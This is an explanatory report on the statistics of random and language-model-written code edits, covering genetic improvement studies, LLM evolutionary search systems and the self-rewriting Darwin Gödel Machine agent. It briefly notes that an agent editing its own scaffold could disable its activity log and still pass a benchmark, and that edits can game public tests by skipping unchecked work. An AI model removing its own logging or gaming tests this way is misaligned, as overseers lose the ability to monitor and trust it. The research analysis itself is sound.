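Estimates based on a few successes are also uncertain. Finding five beneficial edits out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the beneficial fraction, even if the researcher classifies every edit correctly. If none of *n* edits tests as beneficial, the 95% upper limit on the fraction is about 3/*n*, which rises to 3.75/*n* if the tests detect only 80% of real improvements.

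Precise measurements can therefore require many task attempts. To look for gains of 5 points, running 300 children 12 times each on 60 tasks takes 216,000 attempts. Re-testing only some of the children would reduce this number considerably.

### Margins, ties and missing edits

Researchers should set the margin *m* before seeing the results, based on the smallest gain that would matter in practice. Reporting the beneficial fraction for several margins lets readers apply their own standard. Very small margins are hard to interpret, because even changing the whitespace in a prompt moved one small model's score by up to 4.2 points in Rong He's tests.

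When the margin is zero, the beneficial fraction depends on whether ties count as improvements. *Neural Thickets* defines "solution density" as the chance that a random change to a model's weights improves its score by at least *m*, so ties count at *m* = 0. In the 60-task example, counting ties raises the apparent beneficial fraction from 44% to 55%. If an agent gives the same answers every time, an edit that changes only a code comment produces a tie and would count as beneficial.

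Leaving out failed edits inflates the beneficial fraction, while counting them as "no change" makes edits look safer than they are. Rong He's second study scored a failed edit as if the parent were unchanged. That makes sense for predicting which agent a developer will end up with, because the developer would keep the parent. But in the example of 100 edited copies at the start of this report, this scoring would move the 20 fatal edits into the neutral class and raise that class from 41% to 61%.

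Reporting only the edits that survived selection can make edits with no effect look like improvements. If developers test 40 edits with no effect on the 60 tasks and keep every child that scores above 40%, they will keep about 18. Their changelog will show an average gain of nearly 6 points per edit, all of it due to noise.

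## What happens when program code is changed blindly?

An agent's scaffold is an ordinary computer program, and software researchers have been making random changes to such programs for decades. Their experiments can be very large because testing a small piece of code often takes only milliseconds. Noise is also less of a problem because most programs pass or fail a given test consistently, although their running times vary.

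### Copying, deleting and swapping statements

Schulte and colleagues deleted, copied and swapped program statements at random. A copy inserts a duplicate of an existing statement at a random position, so none of these edits creates a statement that wasn't already in the program. The researchers applied the edits both to C source code and to assembly code, the elementary instructions that a compiler produces from the source. One C statement corresponds to about three assembly instructions, so an assembly edit is usually smaller. A source edit can be large, since deleting a loop also deletes everything inside it.

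The researchers then tried to compile each edited program and ran its tests. An edit that prevents compilation is fatal. A program that compiles but fails a test might be useless, or it might get one rare case wrong, so a failed test doesn't distinguish fatal edits from mildly harmful ones. A program that passes every test is a neutral variant. No edit can count as beneficial, because the original program already passes every test.

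### How many blind edits are neutral?

The 22 programs in the study included 14 production systems, such as the compression tool bzip2, along with four standard benchmark programs and four sorting routines. The researchers made at least 200 variants of each program with each kind of edit. To avoid inflating the neutral share, they edited only code that at least one test runs, and they counted variants only once if they compiled to the same optimized code.

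On average, 36.8% of the variants passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. The average was 33.9% for source code and 39.6% for assembly code, but the assembly figures varied much more between programs, reaching 90% for one image-processing tool. Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relation between the share of variants that passed and how much of a program its tests covered. The table shows the averages for the three groups of programs.

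| Programs | Tests | Neutral variants |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting routines | 10 tests that cover all the code | 26.7% |
| Benchmark programs | 1,608 to 13,494 tests that cover 82–96% of statements | 29.8% |
| Production systems | 5 to 360 tests that cover 38% of statements on average | 43.7% |

Later experiments on Java programs found smaller neutral shares. In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019) added, deleted and replaced statements in six widely used libraries. To make the edits more likely to work, their tool inserted only statements that used suitable types of data, and renamed variables to fit. Of 180,207 edited programs, 54.5% compiled and 13.0% passed every test. The 13.0% is the fairer figure to compare with the 33.9% for C source code, because Schulte and colleagues' definition also includes programs that failed to compile. Harrand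 and colleagues instead compare 23.9%, the share of compiled programs that passed. Java's stricter type checking is probably one reason for the lower share.

The largest Java study comes from genetic improvement, a field in which an automated search edits an existing program and keeps changes that improve it, for example by making it faster without failing its tests. Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, used a genetic improvement toolkit to sample random edits to ten Java projects and recorded the result of every edit, rather than searching for good ones. They edited only "hot" methods, which take up most of a program's running time.

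| Edits | Number tried | Compiled | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java statements (Harrand and colleagues) | 180,207 | 54.5% | 13.0% |
| Java statements (Petke and colleagues) | 61,066 | 26.1% | 16.9% |
| Java lines (Petke and colleagues) | 73,301 | 9.4% | 6.2% |

Editing whole lines does more damage than editing statements because a line may contain only part of a statement, such as a closing brace. Nearly all of the extra damage comes from programs failing to compile. Among the programs that compiled, about 65% passed their tests with either kind of edit.

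The pass rate also depends on the kind of edit. In the median project, 30% of statement deletions passed every test, compared with 24% of swaps, 12% of copies and 10% of replacements. Swaps passed often partly because some were really deletions. In about 13% of swaps, one statement contained the other, and Gin replaced the larger statement with the smaller one.

### Which code tolerates change?

Harrand and colleagues spent more than two weeks examining dozens of neutral variants by hand. Some of the edited code had more than one acceptable result. For example, a hash function turns data into a number that helps a program find the data again. Almost any number works, as long as the same data always gives the same number, so deleting one step of the calculation still left a valid hash function.

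Other code was redundant. One method checked for a missing value and filled it in before calling two other methods that each made the same check, so deleting the first check changed nothing. Another method had a line that saved its result for reuse. Without that line, the program gave the same answers but might run more slowly.

Among the variants that compiled, 52% of additions were neutral, compared with 22% of deletions and 15% of replacements. A new assignment to a variable often has no effect because the program overwrites the value before using it. Added "return" statements were rarely neutral, since they end a calculation and can give the wrong result.

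The researchers then designed three kinds of edit for code that seemed likely to tolerate them. The neutral shares below are again percentages of the variants that compiled. For the random edits, that share was 23.9%.

- Adding a call to an existing method was neutral in 66% of cases.
- Replacing one type of data collection with another that offers the same operations was neutral in 58%.
- Making a loop run backward was neutral in 73%.

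Failures often had an understandable cause. For example, one program relied on a collection that kept items in the order they arrived, and it failed its tests when an edit replaced that collection with one that didn't.

A kind of edit can have a high share of neutral results without being useful. The added method calls were wrapped in code that ignored any errors they caused, and the program never used their results. These precautions make an edit safer but also less likely to improve anything.

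### Why errors disappear before reaching the output

A test can detect an edit only if the program runs the edited code, the edit changes some value or decision inside the program, and that change affects the output. Researchers call a failure at the last step "failed disruption propagation".

Suppose a shop's program calculates an order total of $150 and then checks whether it exceeds $100, the threshold for free shipping. If an edit changes the total to $140, the customer still gets free shipping. A test that checks only the shipping decision will pass, because the comparison reduces the total to a yes or no, which is the same for both amounts.

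Long calculations contain many such steps. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) argue in *Dissipative Polynomials* that this loss of information is why changes deep inside software typically have no visible effect, even with many tests. Langdon (2024), in *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, measured the effect in an image-processing program written in C, where more than 53% of the edited versions compiled and produced identical output. Some edits changed the program's internal state more than 30 nested function calls deep. Excluding cases where the program detected an error, almost none of these changes reached the output. But failed disruption propagation occurred in only about 10% of cases overall, so it probably explains a minority of the neutral edits.

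The effect also seems weaker in small pieces of code. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) examines 386 real bugs and reports no failed error propagation within individual methods, although artificial edits to the same methods did produce some. Many of the bugs directly affected the method's return value. The sample may also be biased, since people are less likely to report a bug that never affects the output.

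### Do neutral edits only show that the tests are weak?

Software engineers have long used random edits to judge test suites, a technique called mutation testing. If an edited program still passes, they usually take it as a sign that the tests missed a fault, unless the edit doesn't change what the program does. On this view, a neutral share of 37% mostly reflects weak tests.

Weak tests can inflate the share of edits that pass. When Schulte and colleagues checked only that an edited sorting routine compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of edits passed, compared with about 27% under proper tests. Petke and colleagues tried every possible statement deletion in the hot methods they studied, and the share that passed ranged from 22% to 82% between projects. They suggest that a very high share could be a sign that a project's tests are inadequate.

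Schulte and colleagues reply that well-tested programs still have many neutral variants. They also checked 35 neutral variants of a sorting routine by hand, and all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did unnecessary work. At least 29 of the 35 behaved differently from the original in some way, so a tester using mutation testing would need to add tests that reject them, even though they are correct.

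The hand check is good evidence that neutral edits can be harmless, but it covers one very simple program. Harrand and colleagues offer evidence from larger programs, a set of Java libraries in which the number of tests that ran a statement explained only 0.2% of the variation in how often edits to it were neutral.

That result is only partly reassuring, because a test can run a statement without checking what it does. In one Java library, an edit removed the entire body of a method that converts data types into a form the program can save, and all 624 tests that ran the method still passed. Harrand and colleagues describe the conversion as optional, but a user who needed it would consider the program broken. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) attributes a set of missed faults to tests that could not detect them because the expected answer changed along with the fault. The paper rejects its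 initial explanation, that the errors disappeared on the way to the output, because two setups detected faults differently even though the errors had the same distance to travel.

Weak tests therefore account for part of the neutral share, but probably less than half. The share is 44% in production systems and 27% in thoroughly tested sorting routines, although the two groups also differ in size and complexity. An agent benchmark may be a weaker test than either group's tests, because it usually checks only whether the agent completes its tasks. An edit that disabled the agent's activity log could easily count as neutral.

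### How many blind edits are beneficial?

To measure benefits, researchers need a goal that the original program hasn't fully met. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and set aside a test for each bug. They then made 5,000 neutral variants of each program and ran the hidden tests on them. Of these 55,000 variants, 207 (0.4%) fixed at least one bug, and together those 207 fixed 12 of the 55 bugs.

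The denominator includes only edits that had already passed the ordinary tests. Roughly a third of source edits do so, which means that about 0.13% of all attempted edits, or one in 750, fixed a bug. Only 12% of the successful edits changed code within five lines of the bug. The rest changed something elsewhere that stopped the bug from causing a failure. When the researchers planted up to 15 bugs in one program, the number fixed rose almost in proportion to the number planted. This fits Fisher's model, in which a parent further from the optimum has more beneficial edits available.

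Speed is a more common goal in genetic improvement. The best-known successes describe the result of a whole search, not the share of edits that helped. For example, *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) cites a search that made Bowtie2, a DNA-sequencing program, 70 times faster on average. Searches that repair bugs have the same problem, because their success rate is given per bug rather than per edit. Schulte and colleagues cite one that fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

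Brownlee, Petke and Rasburn (2020) measured speed-ups most directly, in *Injecting Shortcuts for Faster Running Java Code*. They inserted statements that make a program skip part of its work, such as leaving a loop early, at random locations in the hot methods of the video library jCodec. They timed each edited program that passed its tests against the original, running each 30 times and alternating between the two.

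| Result | Edits | Share of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to compile or failed a test | 3,491 | 49.9% |
| Passed, significantly slower | 84 | 1.2% |
| Passed, no significant change in speed | 2,059 | 29.4% |
| Passed, significantly faster | 1,366 | 19.5% |

Chance can't explain most of the speed-ups. If none of the 3,509 passing edits affected speed, about 88 of them would still show up as faster and 88 as slower in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. The actual number of slower programs is close to 88, but the number of faster ones is about 15 times that.

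Even so, 19.5% is probably too high as a general estimate. In a larger sample of the same kinds of edit to jCodec, only 16% passed the tests, compared with 50% in the smaller sample, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 39% of the passing edits in the larger sample also made the program faster, about 6% of all its edits would be beneficial. The researchers also chose a type of edit that was likely to save time, so the edits weren't completely blind. And some of the faster programs may have skipped work that the tests didn't check but users would need.

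Ordinary blind edits have also produced speed-ups. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) searched for faster versions of ten jCodec methods. Of 990 versions made by copying, deleting, replacing or swapping statements, 105 passed the tests and 71 (7.2%) ran faster. Of 948 versions made by inserting shortcuts, 264 passed and 136 (14.3%) ran faster. These percentages are less reliable as estimates of how often a blind edit helps, because the search builds on edits it has already kept and the paper reports no significance test for the speed-ups.

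Noise can easily mislead this kind of search. In the 2020 study, a search of 1,000 versions of each of five methods found apparent improvements of about 4% in three of the methods. In two of those three, the winning edit was a statement that did nothing.

The rate is much lower for fixing bugs (0.13%) than for saving time (6% to 20%), plausibly because a program can often save time by skipping any of several unnecessary steps, while a bug usually requires a more specific change. An agent's score usually rises because the agent now succeeds at tasks it previously failed, which is more like fixing a bug than saving time. So 0.13% is probably the better first guess for blind edits to a scaffold, although an agent that fails 40% of its tasks may have many more faults to fix than a program with five planted bugs.

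## What changes when a language model writes the code edit?

A language model can read the program it is editing, the task description and any error messages, and use them to guide its edits. Most research on such edits concerns short programs for mathematics and optimization, not AI agents. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), established the approach, and open systems such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA followed.

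### How the search works

All these systems repeat the same four steps.

1. Choose a parent from the programs found so far, usually favoring high scores while keeping some variety.
2. Show a language model the parent and its score, often with other programs or error messages, and ask for a better version.
3. Run the child and score it automatically.
4. Keep the child as a possible future parent, or discard it.

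*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives the example of packing circles into a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The program outputs a list of centers and radii, and a checker confirms that the arrangement is valid and adds up the radii. An edit might replace a fixed grid of circles with an optimization routine, or only let an existing routine run longer. The checker always gives the same arrangement the same score, so noise is a smaller problem here than in tests of agents.

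Systems differ in how they choose parents, how much code the model can change and which children they keep, and these choices affect any measured beneficial fraction. *GEPA* (2025) describes a way of choosing parents that favors programs with the best score on many individual test cases, even if their average is lower. The model may rewrite the whole file or return only the lines to replace. One prompt in *LEVI* (2026) asks for small changes of at most 20 lines per block. Some systems keep nearly every child, while others discard any child that doesn't beat its parent.

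### Blind and model-written edits on the same bugs

In an early experiment, *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) directly compared random edits with edits by a language model. The experiment used a very short function that returns whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even, with up to five bugs planted in it: four wrong variable names and one wrong number. An edit succeeded only if the edited function passed every test, so it had to fix all the bugs at once.

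The blind editor replaced random elements of the program with others. The guided editor was a 300-million-parameter language model, small by current standards, trained on programmers' code changes from GitHub. Its only instruction was the message "Fixed bugs."

The blind editor's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of its 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The model's success rate dropped only when the fifth bug was added, which was a different kind of bug from the others. If a blind edit had, for example, a 1% chance of repairing each bug independently, it would have a one-in-10-billion chance of repairing all five. A model that detects one wrong variable name will probably detect the others too, so its repairs aren't independent.

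The model's advantage would often be smaller in a real search, because selection can collect repairs one at a time if each raises the score. It is largest when several changes help only in combination. The model could also use a comment describing what the function should do, which the blind editor couldn't.

### What share of model-written edits help?

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a public dataset built from 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The runs lasted 100 rounds each and together produced 10,479 edits with a recorded parent. The tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Five language models wrote the edits, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

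The paper reports odds ratios for different types of edit, but not the overall share of edits that raised the score. Anyone could calculate that share from the dataset, which includes every program's score. The odds of an improvement are the number of edits that help divided by the number that don't, so an odds ratio of 3.58 means that one type's odds are 3.58 times another's. The share of edits that help could be 5% for one type and 16% for the other, or 20% and 47%, so it can't be calculated from the odds ratio alone.

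The GEPA runs seem to offer a more direct figure. They accepted 429 of 2,137 programs. Twenty-nine of the 2,137 have no parent and are presumably the starting programs of the 29 runs. If GEPA counted all 29 as accepted, it accepted 400 of 2,108 edits, or 19%.

Whether 19% is a beneficial fraction depends on the acceptance rule. GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion* explains that, by default, the system accepts a child only if its total score on a small batch of tasks is strictly higher than its parent's, and *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes the same rule. Under that rule, 19% would be a rough beneficial fraction with a margin of zero, meaning that any gain counts, however small. But GEPA can also be set to accept ties, and Pelleriti and colleagues don't say which rule their runs used. The other three systems recorded every program as accepted, so their acceptance rates don't show how many edits helped.

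If the figure is roughly right, guided edits help far more often than blind edits fix planted bugs, which happened about 0.13% of the time. The comparison is loose because fixing a planted bug takes a more specific change.

### Which edits help most often?

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types. The most common was tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size or a time limit but not the algorithm. The table shows the three types most likely to raise the score.

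| Type of edit | What it does | Edits | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library | 104 | 3.58 |
| Efficiency | Gets the same result with less computation | 464 | 1.61 |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 |

The models therefore mostly made types of edit that were not the most likely to help. This doesn't show that simply adding more libraries would help, because about two-thirds of the edits had more than one label, and a new library often came as part of a larger rewrite. One edit, for example, imported two numerical libraries and also replaced the whole solution method. A language model assigned the labels. In a check of 200 edits, its labels agreed well with a human's overall, but external dependency was the one type that failed the check.

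Tuning also looks better when judged by new records. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new record for their run as among all edits. The odds ratio counts any improvement over the parent, even in programs that never come close to the record. One possible reason for the difference is that a major rewrite can easily improve a weak parent, while a program that already holds the record may have more to gain from small adjustments.

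### Short lineages and restored code

The best program in a run was usually only a few edits from the starting program. The median was six edits for the mathematical problems and four for the contest problems, out of about 100 edits per run. Contest runs typically found their best program about halfway through, and mathematical runs about three-quarters of the way through.

Most of the effort went into branches that contributed no code to the final program. But the 4% to 6% figures don't measure the share of edits that were beneficial, because an edit on an abandoned branch may have improved its parent, and a winning lineage may include an edit that made no difference or even lowered the score.

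In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added were lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. In one lineage, an edit changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, a later edit changed it back, and the same value then disappeared and returned again. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the 30% figure also includes lines that returned with a different number and lines that contain only comments.

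A model that doesn't see a lineage's history may repeat an idea that an earlier version already tried. Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *EvoMem*, saying that existing systems keep rediscovering the same ideas. Their method stores promising ideas from each run and later shows the model the relevant ones. This improved the average result or sped up the search in most of their tests, though the benefit varied between tasks.

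### How much of a gain depends on luck?

Guided edits are still partly random, because a model can respond to the same prompt in many ways. To measure this, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that had set a record and ran each edit's prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always worked but were almost never identical to the record-setting program. In the median case, they reached 0.76 of its score.

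Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. Their evidence is weak, because the ratio compares the new child's total score with the record, rather than comparing their gains over the parent. If a parent scored 0.80 and its record-setting child scored 1.00, a new child scoring 0.76 would reach 76% of the record but be worse than the parent. In one of their examples, the new programs reached 96% of the record but only matched the parent.

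A second attempt would probably score lower even if the tests had no noise. The record-setting program was the best of many attempts, so the model had probably produced an unusually good edit. Repeating the prompt draws another edit from the same distribution, where most edits are worse.

Some later gains also didn't require a language model to keep rewriting the code. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and asked a model once to identify numbers worth tuning, with a sensible range for each. A standard optimization method then tried 24 combinations of values, using the results so far to choose the next one. This improved 22 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the complete run, and 13 matched or beat it. On one geometry problem, tuning raised the score to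 0.886, while the complete run had reached 0.521.

This suggests that a language model is most useful for finding a good algorithm, and that a method that needs less compute can often set the algorithm's adjustable numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this only on mathematical problems, where programs often contain several such numbers.

Apparent gains can also come from fitting the tests too closely. Programming contests score entries on private tests as well as public ones, and the searches used only the public scores. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests. Nine had improved, nine had become worse despite better public scores, and 12 hadn't changed. Six of the nine losses were small (200 rating points or less), but on one problem ShinkaEvolve's program lost 1,610 points while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606.

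### Why are some models better editors?

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the same starting solutions and search procedure on eight tasks, including planning short routes, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data and writing rules for packing items into bins. They analyzed 72,000 candidate solutions. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

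A model's score without search only partly predicted its score with search. Mistral-24B, a mid-sized model, averaged 43 out of 100 without search, while GPT-4o averaged 53. After 30 rounds of search, Mistral-24B had the highest average of all the models, at 82, and GPT-4o averaged 77.

The best predictor was the local refinement rate, which Zhang and colleagues define as the share of valid children that score strictly higher than the parents shown in the prompt. This is close to a beneficial fraction with a margin of zero, but it leaves out children that don't work. Each prompt also included two or three parents, so the rate doesn't compare each child with a single parent. Zhang and colleagues chart the models' rates but don't give the numbers.

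In a statistical analysis of 119 combinations of model and task, a model's ability without search and the average size of its edits together explained 20% of the variation in final scores. Adding the refinement rate raised this to 37%. Average novelty, measured by how much each solution differed from the most similar earlier one, explained about 0.1% on its own.

Novelty predicts so little because selection favors only better solutions, regardless of how different they are. A model can write many unusual programs without helping the search if they all score below their parents. Novelty did help when the current solutions were similar to each other, probably because an unusual solution was then still close to a good one.

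Edit size mattered mainly through the refinement rate, which is how often edits helped. Models that made larger edits got worse final scores, but this relationship almost disappeared once the analysis controlled for the refinement rate. Fisher's model predicts the worse scores, since larger edits are less likely to be improvements.

The correlation between refinement rate and final score is partly built in, because a search that finds more improvements will usually end with a better score. Zhang and colleagues got stronger evidence by replacing some of a good editor's children with children from a weaker editor that had similar ability without search. As the weaker editor's share rose, final scores fell steadily in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently in prompt writing. The two editors may have differed in other ways, though, so the refinement rate may not explain the whole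 effect.

### Many peaks, and edits that go in circles

Small improvements can lead a search to a local peak, a program that no small edit improves even though better programs exist. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found many such peaks with similar scores. They recorded up to 2,000 programs per run on six tasks, using six older models, and linked each new program to its parent programs.

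The score distributions differed greatly between tasks. In most tasks that involved designing routing or packing rules, about 80% of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. In the task of finding an equation for bacterial growth, 98% scored far from the best, because a small change to an equation can greatly change how well it fits.

These results pool all the programs from a search that kept choosing good parents, so they are not distributions of fitness effects. Liu and colleagues also scaled the scores from the worst program found to the best, so one terrible program could place nearly all the others in the best fifth of the range. Still, the results suggest that the same editor can face very different odds on different tasks.

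To escape a local peak, a search needs edits that change a program's structure. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested whether models keep producing such edits without selection. They asked a model to change a small program that steers an agent around a grid, then to change the result, and so on for 300 edits. They accepted every valid program and never measured fitness. For comparison, a blind editor repeatedly replaced a random part of the program with random code.

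They counted distinct programs and distinct structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as turning left instead of right. The table shows averages per chain of 300 edits. The model was always Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Instruction or method | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
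| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Blind replacement | About 270 | About 143 |

Under most instructions, the model returned to programs it had already written, and some chains ended up alternating between two versions. Across 50 instructions, the median chain contained only about ten structures. Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures, more than the blind editor.

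When a model writes the same program more than once, a search is less likely to find an improvement than the number of edits suggests. As a simplified example, suppose 1% of the distinct programs a model could write are improvements. The chance of finding no improvement is about 5% if 300 edits produce 300 different programs, but about 59% if they produce only 52.

Real searches should return to earlier programs less often than these chains did. Gurkan and colleagues showed the model only the current program and didn't ask it to improve anything, so nothing discouraged it from going back to an earlier one. Their programming language was also very small. In EvoTrace, some edits to ordinary code still restored earlier lines even with selection, though restoring one line is much less serious than returning to a whole program. A better instruction may be the simplest remedy, since one of the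 instructions in the table produced as much variety as blind editing.

### Does evolution add much to the model?

If model-written edits are often useful but can get stuck, generating new programs might work better than continuing to edit old ones. Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple alternatives to evolutionary search. Independent sampling uses a model to generate many programs from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, before generating another batch.

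The table shows how many tasks each method solved at least as well as an established evolutionary system with a similar budget.

| Tasks | Compared with | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimization problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Sequential sampling was competitive in all three areas. Independent sampling did poorly in the machine-learning competitions, so seeing earlier programs probably helps there, even when they aren't selected by score.

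These results cast doubt on how much the elaborate procedures for choosing parents and managing populations add. They don't show that random edits would do as well, because a language model wrote the programs in every method. The results are compatible with models supplying much better variation than random edits do.

How people set up a problem sometimes mattered more than the search method. On one mathematical problem, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method they tested reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it.

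Other evidence favors better search procedures. SkyDiscover's developers report that their newer evolutionary methods scored 22% to 30% higher on average than OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on 172 open-ended problems, with 100 programs per problem. These figures compare evolutionary systems with each other, so they don't show how much any of them gains over simple sampling. *LEVI* argues that a stronger search procedure can make up for a smaller model. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

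Sampling from scratch may also be less useful for agents than for short programs. A model can write a circle-packing program in one response, but a mature scaffold may contain thousands of lines that already work. Keeping that code is a good reason to edit a parent instead.

Gideoni and colleagues tested the methods on small scaffolds, which made several calls to a language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Every automated method chose a scaffold that did worse on new questions than a simple design that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The main problem was that the searches scored each scaffold on only about 100 answers, so they often selected one that had scored well by chance. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds, one found by independent sampling was about as good as the simple design using ten answers per question.

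Testing one scaffold typically cost $1 to $10, while ShinkaEvolve's model-written edits cost only about three or four cents each, so an edit's quality matters more than its price. Suppose one in 750 blind edits improved a scaffold, as in the experiment with planted bugs, compared with one in five model-written edits, as the GEPA runs might suggest. Testing would then cost $750 to $7,500 per improvement with blind edits and $5 to $50 with model-written ones, before any retesting. Both rates come from other kinds of program, so the real gap between them could be much smaller or larger, but blind edits would be cheaper per improvement only if the gap were very small.

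## How often does an edit to an agent's own code improve it?

Some coding agents now rewrite their own scaffolds, so researchers can study edits to whole agents as well as to short programs. The best evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its developers published the logs of their runs, including the failed edits. It tests each new version of the agent on coding tasks, whereas Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help.

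### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple agent whose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could run commands and view or replace whole files. The model's weights stayed fixed, so each edit could change only the agent's code, including its prompts and tools. A run consisted of 80 attempts at an edit, all following the same steps.

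1. The system picks a parent from its archive of working agents. It favors agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. It usually picks one task at random from those the parent failed. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of that failure, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, without seeing the failed task.
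4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that scores above 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

These stages are for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% in a run of about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits included a tool for replacing a short piece of text instead of a whole file, and a procedure that attempts a task several times and has a model choose the best attempt. Two of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

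The highest score in an archive is partly luck, but later tests suggest that much of this gain was real. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%.

Some of the edits clearly helped, but the rise doesn't show how many, because a few large gains among 80 attempts could produce it.

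### How much did each edit change the score?

Rong He calculated the effects of individual edits from the logs. Besides the main run, the logs cover two comparison runs on each benchmark. In one, the original agent edited all its descendants, so the editor never improved. In the other, agents edited themselves but there was no archive, and each working child replaced its parent whatever its score. The table shows the change in score from parent to child on SWE-bench, in percentage points.

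| Run | Edits scored | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing with an archive | 39 | +1.1 | 7.2 |
| Original agent edits all descendants | 24 | −0.7 | 6.9 |
| Self-editing without an archive | 25 | +0.1 | 3.3 |

The average effects are small, but individual edits change many task results. In the main run, a typical edit fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The standard error of that run's average is 7.2/√39, or about 1.2 points, so the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

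### What would happen in 100 attempts?

These figures allow a rough estimate of the distribution of fitness effects. In the main run, 49% of attempts yielded a working agent. Removing the evaluation noise leaves a real spread of about 6.4 points. If the real effects follow a normal curve with a mean of 1.1 points, the expected number of gains above 5 points in 100 attempts is

49 × [1 − Φ((5 − 1.1)/6.4)] ≈ 13.

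The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Result | Attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No working agent | 51 |
| Loses more than 5 points | 8 |
| Loses up to 5 points | 13 |
| Gains up to 5 points | 15 |
| Gains more than 5 points | 13 |

About 28% of edits are beneficial if any gain counts, and 13% if the gain must exceed 5 points. These estimates are uncertain even if the curve's shape is right, because the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −1.2 to +3.4 points. Across that range, the number of gains above zero varies from 21 to 34, and the number above 5 points from 8 to 20.

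The normal curve is also an assumption, and 39 edits are too few to check it well. Suppose half of the working edits had no effect and the other half had larger effects, with the same overall average and spread. Only about 15 attempts in 100 would then gain anything, and about 9 would gain more than 5 points.

The noise is also uncertain, because the 3.3-point estimate comes from the run without an archive, where agents scored close to 20%. Scores near 50% usually vary more. If the noise in the main run were a quarter larger, the real spread would be 5.9 points instead of 6.4, which would hardly change the estimate.

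Both estimates are far above 0.13%, the share of blind edits that fixed a planted bug in ordinary programs. But none of these runs included blind edits to the agent, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the language model's guidance.

### Did the failed task steer the edit?

Across the 145 edits in Rong He's test, the child solved the task that prompted the edit in 12 cases, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The system picks that task at random, so the parent's other failures serve as a fair control group. Rong He borrowed the idea from Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, whose 1943 experiment tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or regardless of it.

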